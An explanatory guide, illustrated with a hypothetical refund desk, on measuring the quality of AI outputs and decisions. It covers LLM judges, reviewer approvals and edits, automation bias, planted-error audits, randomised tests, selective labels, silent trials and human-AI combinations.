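*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends at least 30 human labels for each system in a comparison and treats 15 as the minimum for using PPI. It also advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 (a kappa of about 0.6) and ignoring the judge if ρ² is below 0.2.

The method works with 30 labels, but the refund desk's margin would be 11.7 points, which is too wide for a precise answer. The next table shows roughly how many labels the desk would need for smaller margins if 80% of replies are good and the judge scores another 5,000 replies. The better judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90.

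| Target margin | Human labels alone | PPI++ with the current judge | PPI++ with the better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 246 | 166 | 83 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 474 | 245 |
| ±2 points | 1,537 | 1,115 | 615 |

These numbers hold only if the shop picks the replies at random. If it is comparing two AIs on the same customers, it should label both replies to each customer it picks. It must also keep these labels apart from any it uses to improve the judge. If an employee reads the disagreements and rewrites the judge's prompt to fix them, the judge will look more accurate on those replies than on new ones, and the correction will be too small.

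Perfect agreement between the judge and the human labels on a small sample also needs care, because PPI then treats the judge as flawless. The same paper suggests adding two imaginary replies for each system, one that the judge wrongly passed and one that it wrongly failed, and disclosing this in the results.

For a margin of five points, the current judge saves the shop 80 labels. At two minutes per reply, that is less than three hours of reading, so for a single estimate it may be simpler to label 246 replies without the judge. The saving matters much more when labels take longer to produce. In EuroExec, an expert took about 50 minutes to grade one answer, so 80 fewer labels would save about 67 hours.

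## What do approvals, edits and reversals say about quality?

When an employee checks an AI's drafts before they go out, software can easily record what the employee does with each one. At the refund desk, someone opens every draft and sends, edits or discards it. Days later, the shop may have to correct the reply or reverse the payment, and the customer may then complain. The shop gets this record for all 10,000 cases a month, but most of these signals appear only if somebody notices a fault and thinks it worth acting on.

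| Signal | Delay | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted unchanged** | Minutes | An employee was willing to send the draft | Whether the employee read it |
| **Edited** | Minutes | The employee wanted something different | Whether the change fixed an error or was a matter of taste |
| **Rejected** | Minutes | The employee did not use the draft | Whether the draft was bad or the message needed no reply |
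| **Reverted** | Days | Somebody found a mistake and took the trouble to undo it | Mistakes that nobody found or that people put up with |
| **Complained about** | Weeks | A customer was unhappy enough to write | Customers who leave quietly, and whether the complaint was fair |

Some of the later signals, such as a reversed payment, can appear only for cases the shop approved.

### Edits, rejections and reverts

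Edit distance is the number of characters or words someone must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the reply that went out. It is a common measure in research on AI-drafted replies to patients, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. It doesn't measure how much the changes mattered. Changing "30 days" to "14 days" replaces two characters and prevents a false promise, while cutting an apology from thirty words to ten is a much larger edit that may fix nothing. In the live pilots the review covers, clinicians edited nearly every draft, and the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so some edits may have been trims.

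A draft that someone uses may not have saved them time either. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that used 146,000 conversations to compare AI drafts with real replies. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

Rejection rates depend on which drafts the evaluator counts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals used 19.4% of AI drafts, but the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no response. Suppose the refund desk's AI drafts 1,000 replies, 800 of them to messages that need no answer, and employees use 150. The shop could report that employees used 15% of all the drafts or 75% of the drafts they needed.

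A revert is stronger evidence of a fault because a user who goes back to an earlier version loses time and progress. *Evaluating AI Agents at Production Scale* (Kryzhanouski, 2025) describes a company whose AI generates thousands of mobile apps a day and which treats reverts as a sign of real dissatisfaction for this reason. However, some users tolerated mediocre apps and others reverted over cosmetic details, and the company could use reverts to tell when the AI had failed but not when it had succeeded.

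The shop can learn more from these signals by keeping the original draft, the employee's action and the final text. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for software requirements. Someone at the shop can then read a sample of edits and sort them into corrected facts, corrected policy and changes of tone.

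### Approval rates also measure the reviewer

Suppose 10% of the AI's drafts are bad and employees mistakenly refuse 2% of the good ones. If the catch rate is the share of bad drafts that employees refuse, then

approval rate = 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × (1 − catch rate)

The table compares a careful reviewer, a lax one, and the careful reviewer with an AI that writes half as many bad drafts.

| | Careful reviewer (catches 60%) | Lax reviewer (catches 20%) | Careful reviewer, better AI |
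|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 92.2% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Bad replies sent per 10,000 drafts | 400 | 800 | 200 |

Laxer review raises the approval rate more than halving the AI's errors does, while doubling the number of bad replies that reach customers.

A rising approval rate can mislead even when the AI has improved and the reviewer is sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who stops checking a draft when another minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute. The chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Suppose κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error wastes 600 minutes. The reviewer then spends about 12 minutes on each draft from an AI that errs 10% of the time, and about 4 minutes if the AI errs 2% of the time. Either way, 0.85% of drafts go out with an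 error. The approval rate rises from 91% to 99%, but customers see no improvement because the reviewer spends less time checking the better AI's drafts.

That result assumes a reviewer who knows the AI's error rate. Lijo also tested a reviewer who was wrong about the rate, but that reviewer was an AI model, so the experiment is not direct evidence about people. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their real error rate, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

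Records from software projects show that human review changes over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from AI agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. (Many of the other reviews only left comments.) Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the reviewers' first and last tenths of reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

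Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But the AI agents received updates that year, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The study did not measure code quality, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organisations, human comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on other changes. Sometimes changes are approved without any review. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examines, most changes that people made with AI closed without an explicit review.

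### How often people accept wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the reviewer is, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures, supposedly from an AI, against tables in company reports. Participants caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a rule in the instructions. At the refund desk, this would mean employees catch most wrong order numbers but miss many misapplied policies.

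Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one of the AI's. They rejected fewer figures, both correct and wrong, so their overall accuracy did not fall. People with favourable views of AI missed more errors, and a bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. Because everyone saw the AI's figures, the experiment cannot show how many of the missed errors came from trusting the AI and how many from the difficulty of the task. It does suggest that if employees can approve a draft with one click but have to write a new reply to reject it, the rejection rate will be too low.

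In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, and then saw an AI's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct judgement, and in 29, correct advice led them to fix a wrong one. Because the AI was right in many of the 560 assessments, the experts must have followed more than 7% of its wrong advice. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

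People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that 9.0% of a sample of the US public and 3.9% of West Point cadets followed incorrect AI advice, but rejecting correct advice was more common in both groups. Reviewers who tend to reject correct advice would give a good system a low approval rate.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that showed a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of images correctly, down from 82.3%, and inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, down from 79.7%.

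The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not, and that the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. That is somewhat reassuring because refund employees are doing their own jobs, but they may also be tired and in a hurry. Because the results vary so much, the shop has to measure its own catch rate rather than take one from the literature.

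### Measuring the reviewer

In a blind second review, another person judges a sample of the same drafts without knowing what the AI recommended or what the first reviewer decided. The sample should include both approved and refused drafts. Suppose the careful reviewer approves 9,220 drafts and refuses 780, and a second reader finds that 9 of 200 approved drafts and 77 of 100 refused drafts are bad. Scaled up, that is about 415 bad drafts approved and 600 refused, so the first reviewer caught about 59% of the bad drafts. Reading these 300 drafts takes ten hours at two minutes each, and the estimate is still rough. Allowing only for chance in the sample of 200 approved drafts, the catch rate could be from 44% to 73%.

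The second reader can also be wrong, or just stricter than the first. In METR's study, for example, maintainers rejected some changes that their own projects had previously merged.

Blind review also shows whether an apparent time saving is real. Lijo recommends auditing finished work done with and without the AI, because a reviewer who skips checking looks faster. If the AI saves three minutes per reply but adds three bad replies per hundred, it is worth using only if a bad reply takes the shop less than 3/0.03 = 100 minutes to fix.

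Planting errors measures the catch rate more directly. The method is well established in airport security, where software inserts an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection* (2020) notes that this also makes screeners more vigilant, and *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) describes using it to train people on threats they would rarely see. The refund desk could mix 50 deliberately bad drafts into a month's work and use software to stop them from reaching customers. If employees catch 30, the catch rate is 60%, with an interval from 46% to 72%.

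The Rogan–Gladen correction, with an employee in place of the judge, then turns the approval rate on ordinary drafts into the share that are bad:

share bad = (0.98 − approval rate) / (catch rate − 0.02) = (0.98 − 0.922) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 10%

Even if employees refuse exactly 2% of good drafts, the answer could be anywhere from 8% to 13%, given the interval for the catch rate.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones. If the shop plants mostly typing mistakes and employees catch 82% of them, the formula gives 7% bad drafts instead of 10%. Employees who know about the planting may also read more carefully. That is good for customers, but the measured catch rate may not hold once the planting stops.

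Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This suits categories and refund decisions, but an employee who has already written a whole reply gains little from the AI's draft. For replies, the shop could ask only for the main facts, such as whether the customer qualifies for a refund. The shop can also hide the AI's recommendation in a random 5% of cases. If employees reach the AI's decision 88% of the time without seeing it, and approve it 96% of the time when they do see it, the recommendation changes about 8% of decisions. To see whether those changes are improvements, a reader who doesn't know which decision was the AI's can check a sample of cases where the employee's own decision differed from it.

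*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends tracking whether reviewers disagree with the AI less over time, moving them between tasks, and dropping volume targets that discourage careful reading. Yu and colleagues also suggest a second inspection after one person makes a long run of approvals. These measures may improve review, but the shop would still need to plant errors or run a blind second review to find out whether they did.

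### What large studies of logged work can show

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly.

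The number of faults can rise even when the share of changes reverted is stable. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times theirs. The company was therefore undoing more changes than before, though they made up a smaller share of all changes.

Review also changed. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. With less human review, fewer faults may be found, which would keep reverts low even if quality had fallen. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

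The study's evidence on quantity is stronger. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting AI with coworkers in the same months, and they attribute an increase of roughly 1.5 times to AI use. The rest of the doubling happened for everyone at once, so AI may or may not have caused it. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

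In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked output from code changes through to app use. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers one year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 people. After developers adopted all three generations of tools, their commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. In four app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow.

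Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between commits and releases to the human work that follows a commit, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch, so the gap is not a measure of bad code. Weak demand for the new apps could mean that they are poor or that users have not found them yet, and the data cannot distinguish the two. The study does establish that a count from an early stage can greatly overstate the effect on finished output. If the refund desk's AI doubles the number of drafts, the shop should look at how many customers' problems it resolves.

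### Randomised comparison on live users

To compare two versions of the AI, the shop can randomly assign each customer to one of them. Other differences between the groups are then due to chance, so a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the version. The shop should assign customers instead of single messages so that nobody deals with both versions. Every employee should review drafts from both without knowing which is which. If one version's drafts take so long to check that employees rush the other's, the rushing will also affect the results.

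Such a test measures the average effect but not the effect on any one case, because nobody sees how the same customer would have fared with the other version. Lijo reanalysed METR's randomised trial of AI coding tools, in which developers worked more slowly with AI on average, and found that the results are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere between 3% and 82% of the 246 tasks.

The time a test takes depends mostly on how common the outcome is and how small a difference matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level,

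cases per version ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With 10,000 cases a month, the refund desk would need:

| Outcome | Change to detect | Cases, both versions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee edits the draft | 50% to 45% | 3,100 | 9 days |
| Customer complains | 4% to 3% | 10,600 | 1 month |
| Chargeback | 0.5% to 0.4% | 141,000 | 14 months |

The shop would also have to wait several weeks for the last chargebacks to arrive. Even large trials can be imprecise. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three company experiments on an early code-completion assistant, with 4,867 developers. Completed tasks rose by 26%, but the standard error was 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

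These waiting times may lead a team to judge a test by edits or approvals. Randomisation can show that a new version caused a change in approvals, but not that more approvals mean better replies. Suppose 10% of the current version's drafts are bad, and employees catch 60% of those. A new version writes 12% bad drafts, but so fluently that employees catch only 20% of them. A randomised test would correctly find that the new version raises approvals from 92.2% to 95.8%, but the number of bad replies sent per 10,000 drafts would also rise from 400 to 960.

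Customer ratings are just as convenient and have their own bias. Kryzhanouski's company ran live comparisons with like and dislike buttons and found that users pressed "dislike" when their apps crashed but often pressed neither button when the apps worked. Votes like these can help show which version fails more often, but they are weak evidence of which of two working versions is better.

The shop can avoid both the long wait and the misleading metric by having someone read a random sample of the replies each version sent, without knowing which version wrote them. In the example, 4.3% of the current version's sent replies are bad, compared with 10% of the new one's. Reading about 320 replies from each version would be enough to detect that difference and would take roughly 21 hours in total.

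## How should a system that approves, denies or escalates be tested?

An employee can stop a bad draft before it reaches the customer, but if the AI decides the refund itself, a mistake takes effect immediately. The decision also determines which mistakes the shop will find out about.

### Where to set the thresholds

Suppose the refund desk's AI estimates the probability p that the shop owes a refund. Paying a refund that the shop doesn't owe costs it $40 on average. Refusing one that it does owe costs $120 in bank fees and lost custom. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Approving costs (1 − p) × $40 on average and denying costs p × $120, so the AI should approve when

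p > cost of wrong approval / (cost of wrong approval + cost of wrong denial) = 40 / (40 + 120) = 25%

The shop should therefore pay some requests that are probably unjustified, because wrong denials cost three times as much.

The AI can also escalate a case to an employee. If the employee's review costs $4 and is always right, the AI should approve only when p is above 90%, where approving costs less than $4 on average. It should deny only when p is below 3.3% and escalate everything in between. If employees get 10% of escalated cases wrong, the AI should escalate only when p is between 7% and 67%. Even a perfect review is never worth more than $30 here, which is the expected cost of either approving or denying at p = 25%.

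These thresholds should change with the amount at stake. If a wrong approval for a sofa costs $900, a $4 review by a reliable employee is worthwhile unless the AI assigns at least a 99.6% probability that approval is correct.

Wrong approvals and wrong denials can also hurt different people. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that a bad loan mostly hurts the lender, while a wrongly refused loan mostly hurts the applicant. The refund desk's $120 for a wrong denial covers only the shop's own losses. If the shop also counted $80 of harm to the customer, the total would be $200, and the approval threshold would fall from 25% to about 17%.

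The formula needs calibrated probabilities. Without them, its decisions are "optimal in name only", as the textbook chapter *Cost-Sensitive Learning* puts it. Disagreement between models can also trigger escalation. *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort* (Tavakoli and Zamani, 2025) used four models, all now old, to rate the questions a search engine asks to clarify a query. Sending people only the items with low confidence or high disagreement cut human work by 24% to 45% with little loss of quality.

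### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of cases that the AI decides without a person, and risk is the error rate among those cases. To draw a risk–coverage curve, the evaluator ranks labelled cases from most to least confident and computes the risk for the top 1%, the top 2% and so on. Suppose the refund desk does this with 1,000 cases:

| Cases automated | Wrong decisions | Risk | Error rate among the cases just added |
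|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1% | 1% |
| 700 | 14 | 2% | 4.5% |
| 800 | 24 | 3% | 10% |
| 900 | 45 | 5% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 9% | 45% |

If the confidence scores carried no information, the risk would be about 9% at every level of coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules, uses this constant risk as its baseline. It also reports how much a system can automate at a chosen level of risk. At a risk of 2%, the refund desk can automate 70% of cases, though the shop should confirm this on new cases because it used the current ones to choose the cut-off.

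The last column is more useful than the risk for deciding how far to automate. If an average error costs $60 and a perfect review costs $4, automating more cases saves money only while fewer than 4/60, or 6.7%, of the added cases are wrong. The shop should therefore stop at about 700 cases. Going from 700 to 800 would cause $600 of errors to save $400 of reviewing, even though the risk at 800 is only 3%.

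Employees also make mistakes, particularly on the hard cases that the AI passes to them. If they get 10% of those wrong, the total error rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4% with 700 cases automated. It is also 4.4% with 800, so the shop can review a hundred fewer cases without losing accuracy.

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that this area estimates the average risk if someone picked the coverage at random, which no organization would do. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) also argues against averaging risks at different cut-offs this way. Pooling results from several versions of a model causes another problem, because 90% confidence may mean something different in each. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*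 (2026), which studies a system that refers uncertain smears to a person, notes that the area under a pooled curve can differ a good deal from the average of the separate areas.

### The outcomes nobody sees

A risk–coverage curve requires a label for every case, but an approval system doesn't produce reliable labels for the requests it denies. Suppose the refund desk approves 8,000 of 10,000 requests. Approved customers send the item back, so the shop can check whether it was really broken, and 2% of the approvals (160) prove wrong. Denied customers keep the item, so the shop can't check it. Some dispute the charge with their bank, but many don't, and a dispute doesn't prove that the shop was wrong.

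If all 2,000 denials were right, the total error rate would be 160/10,000, or 1.6%. If all were wrong, it would be 2,160/10,000, or 21.6%. The records alone cannot narrow that range.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave this difficulty its name. The difficulty is common wherever a decision screens people out. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers have found that testing credit algorithms on approved applicants misrepresents the algorithms' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

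Old records can show whether a new system would avoid past wrong approvals, but not whether it would correct past wrong denials. D'Amour once advised a small-loans company that wanted to compare an AI with its loan officers. When the AI denied an applicant an officer had approved, the company could look up whether the borrower had repaid. When the AI approved an applicant an officer had denied, there had been no loan and so there was no repayment record to check.

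### Random audits

The most direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of denials. Suppose the shop asks 200 of the 2,000 denied customers to return the item at the shop's expense and finds that it should have paid 30 of them. That is 15% of the sample, or about 300 of the 2,000 denials, so the total error rate is (160 + 300)/10,000 = 4.6%. The 95% margin of error on the denial error rate is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/200), or 5 percentage points. Since denials are a fifth of all cases, this adds a margin of one point to the total error rate.

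Two hundred investigations have narrowed the range from 20 points to about two. But this works only if the sample is random and nearly complete. Investigating only customers who complained would probably make the denials look worse than they are. If 20 of the 200 customers don't answer and the shop counts their denials as correct, the true share of wrong denials in the sample could be up to 10 points higher than the measured share.

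In lending, no investigation can show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. To find out whether such applicants repay, the lender has to approve some it would normally reject and accept the losses. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* proves that in a simple case, where the lender ignores differences between applicants, the best policy sets an approval threshold that becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. Early approvals are more useful because the lender can use what it learns from them for longer.

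### Lenient and strict reviewers

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction that needs no new investigations. It relies on some reviewers approving more than others.

Suppose the shop assigns 1,000 requests at random to each of two employees. Ana approves 900, of which 40 prove wrong, and Ben approves 800, of which 30 prove wrong. The AI then ranks Ana's 900 approvals and removes the 100 that look least justified. If 18 of the remaining 800 are wrong, the AI has matched Ben's approval rate with 12 fewer wrong approvals. Because the requests were assigned at random, both employees had about the same number of unjustified ones, so the AI must also have made about 12 fewer wrong denials than Ben.

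The method can't test an AI that would approve more than Ana does. It also keeps Ana's 100 denials, so it tests the AI on requests she has already screened. If the AI would have approved many of those 100, it could do better or worse on its own than the test shows. And if Ana gets the easy cases because she is new, the comparison with Ben is meaningless.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to study bail in the United States, where nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In a simulation of a policy that no court had tried, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or jail 42% fewer people without increasing crime. The simulated reductions covered every category of crime, including violent crime, which matters because a judge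 may care about more than the overall crime rate.

### Running the AI silently

In a silent trial, the AI decides live cases but nobody sees or acts on its decisions. Such trials are good at finding faults that tests on old data miss. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested an early model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants would need kidney surgery. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.90 on stored images. On new patients it was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model classified every kidney there as obstructed. Most of the drop came from the file format. The model had been trained on JPEGs but the new images were PNGs, and converting them to JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85.

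A silent trial can also reveal that the test cases were badly chosen. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models in hospitals, gives the example of a test set that excludes patients based on information available only after the prediction. The refund desk would make the same mistake if it tested only on requests that later closed without a dispute.

But a silent trial doesn't provide the missing outcomes. In the kidney study, the "true" label was whether surgeons operated, which is itself a human decision. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true.

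The refund desk could combine a silent trial with an audit. Suppose employees make the decisions and the AI disagrees with them on 500 of the 10,000 requests:

- The AI would deny 200 requests that employees approved. The returned items show that the shop owed 110 of these refunds and did not owe 90, so the AI would make 20 more errors than the employees here.
- The AI would approve 300 requests that employees denied. If the shop owed all of these refunds, the AI would make 300 fewer errors, and if it owed none, 300 more.

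Overall, the AI could make anywhere from 280 fewer errors to 320 more. The shop can ignore the cases on which the two agree, which add equally to both error rates. It therefore investigates a random 100 of the 300 denials on which they disagree and finds that it owed 70 of the refunds. At that rate, the AI would be right on 210 of the 300 and wrong on 90, which means 120 fewer errors. Subtracting the 20 extra errors leaves about 100 fewer, give or take 50. If the shop had spread the same 100 investigations over all 2,000 denials, only about 15 would have covered cases of disagreement.

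A silent trial still can't show how employees would respond to the AI's advice, or whether dishonest customers would learn what it lets through.

### Reweighting logged decisions

If the old system made some of its decisions by chance, and the shop recorded the probabilities, it can estimate how a new policy would have performed. The inverse-propensity estimate is

estimate = average of (new policy's probability of the logged decision / old policy's probability of it) × outcome

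Suppose the old system approved a random 90% of requests with a photograph and a random 20% of those without. The shop wants to know how often it would pay wrongly if it approved everything:

| | Requests | Approved | Wrong approvals | Weight | Estimated wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With photograph** | 1,000 | 900 | 18 | 1/0.9 | 20 |
| **Without photograph** | 1,000 | 200 | 30 | 1/0.2 | 150 |

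The estimate is 170 wrong approvals in 2,000 requests, or 8.5%. The raw error rate among approvals is 48/1,100, or 4.4%, which is too low because the old system approved few of the riskier requests. The weights correct this but make the estimate less precise. Each approval without a photograph represents five requests, and the margin of error on the 8.5% is about 2.5 percentage points.

The method assumes that the logged probabilities describe how the decisions were made. If employees approved requests without a photograph when the customer sounded honest on the phone, the 200 approvals are not a random fifth, and weighting them will understate the errors. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that, when past decision-makers saw more than the records contain, an evaluator may be able to calculate only a range of possible values.

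### When past decisions followed a fixed rule

Now suppose the old system never approved a request without a photograph. The probability of approving one was zero, so the weight would be 1/0. The log contains no such approvals, so the program never performs that division. It adds up the 20 estimated errors from requests with a photograph and reports 20/2,000, or 1%, when the true figure is 8.5%.

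*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) states that avoiding this requires the old policy to have had some chance of taking an action wherever the new one might take it. Otherwise, the estimate is wrong by the average outcome of the actions that the old policy never took, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. Leaving out the unsupported cases makes the estimate more stable, but *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this changes the population being measured and may remove the cases of interest, which for the refund desk are the customers it always turned away.

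Fixed rules are normal in approval systems, and they affect each remedy differently:

| Method | Main assumptions | If past decisions followed a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Random audit** | Investigation finds the right answer, and nearly everyone responds | Still works |
| **Lenient and strict reviewers** | Random assignment and real differences in leniency | Fails, because all reviewers approve the same requests |
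| **Silent trial** | The trial period resembles later use | Still finds technical faults, but the denials have no outcomes |
| **Inverse-propensity estimate** | Known probabilities, none of them zero where the new policy would act | Fails |

When the system uses a fixed cut-off, *DEPLOYR* suggests comparing cases just above and just below it, which are probably similar in other ways. The refund desk could compare customers who wrote on day 14 with those who wrote on day 15, to see whether a denial makes customers less likely to order again. The result would provide little evidence about customers who write on day 40.

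The shop can avoid the problem in future by approving a small random share of the requests that its rule would deny and recording the probability. At 5%, each of those approvals stands for 20 requests, so the estimates will be rough at first.

### Why agreement with past decisions is a weak standard

Past decisions are the easiest labels for a company to obtain. Testing an AI against them shows how well it has learned the company's practice, but not whether that practice was right. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, trained a small model on past warranty claims to recommend repairs and other corrective actions. In about 80% of test cases, its recommendation was nearly identical to the recorded action, which the researchers call the ground truth. This is good evidence that the model learned the company's practice.

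Suppose the refund desk's past decisions were wrong in 460 of 10,000 cases, as the audit suggested. An AI that copied every decision would score 100% for agreement and repeat all 460 errors. An AI that was always right would score 95.4%. An AI that copied those errors and added 460 of its own would also score 95.4%, even though it would be wrong in 9.2% of cases, twice as often as the employees.

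A score based on agreement with human decisions counts the AI as wrong even when its decision is better than the human's. An AI trained on human decisions can avoid some of their faults. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* models hiring and finds that random variation in people's choices can help an algorithm learn to be less biased than they are, though removing the bias completely requires extreme conditions.

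Some methods reintroduce the same weakness when they fill in missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work that treats a case as truly bad if several reviewers consistently reject it. If every employee at the refund desk misreads the same policy, this method would label their shared mistake as correct.

Agreement is still a useful first check. An AI that agrees with employees on only 70% of requests probably has a fault, and reading the disagreements is a quick way to find it.

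### A person, an AI or both

Most approval systems combine an AI with a person, and the combination can do worse than one of them alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined experiments on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations.

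A shop that only compares employees with and without the AI could therefore find a real improvement but miss that the AI alone would do better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites an older case in which people were right 55% of the time, people with AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%.

The second result is less certain than the first because it rests on 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and because picking the better performer after seeing noisy results slightly favours working alone. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the averages don't reliably predict how any one workflow will perform. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments may explain this.

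A large breast screening trial tested such a division. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women randomly assigned to standard screening, where two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

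Screening has selective labels too, because doctors don't do biopsies on women whose scans look normal. The researchers waited two years to see which of these women developed cancer:

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The difference between the groups in cancers that appeared between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial did show that the AI group was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance. Some of the gain in sensitivity may come from slow cancers that would not have appeared within two years, since these count as successes when found but not as failures when missed. At least one radiologist read each scan, so the trial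 can't show how the AI, which dates from 2021 and 2022, would have done alone.

The refund desk doesn't need to wait for the missing outcomes to find out whether the AI's advice helps its employees. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove that randomly choosing the cases in which people see the advice is enough to measure the difference in error rates. If the two kinds of error count equally,

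change in error rate = 2 × change in wrong approvals − change in approvals

with each change measured as a share of all cases. Suppose employees approve 80% of requests without advice and 83% with it, while wrong approvals rise from 1.6% to 2.0% of all requests. Of the three extra points of approvals, 0.4 are wrong and 2.6 are right. Because both groups contain about the same share of justified requests, wrong denials must have fallen by 2.6 points. Total error has fallen by 2.2 points, although nobody knows the error rate of either group. This requires that the advice affects outcomes only through the employee's decision, so customers should not know who received it.

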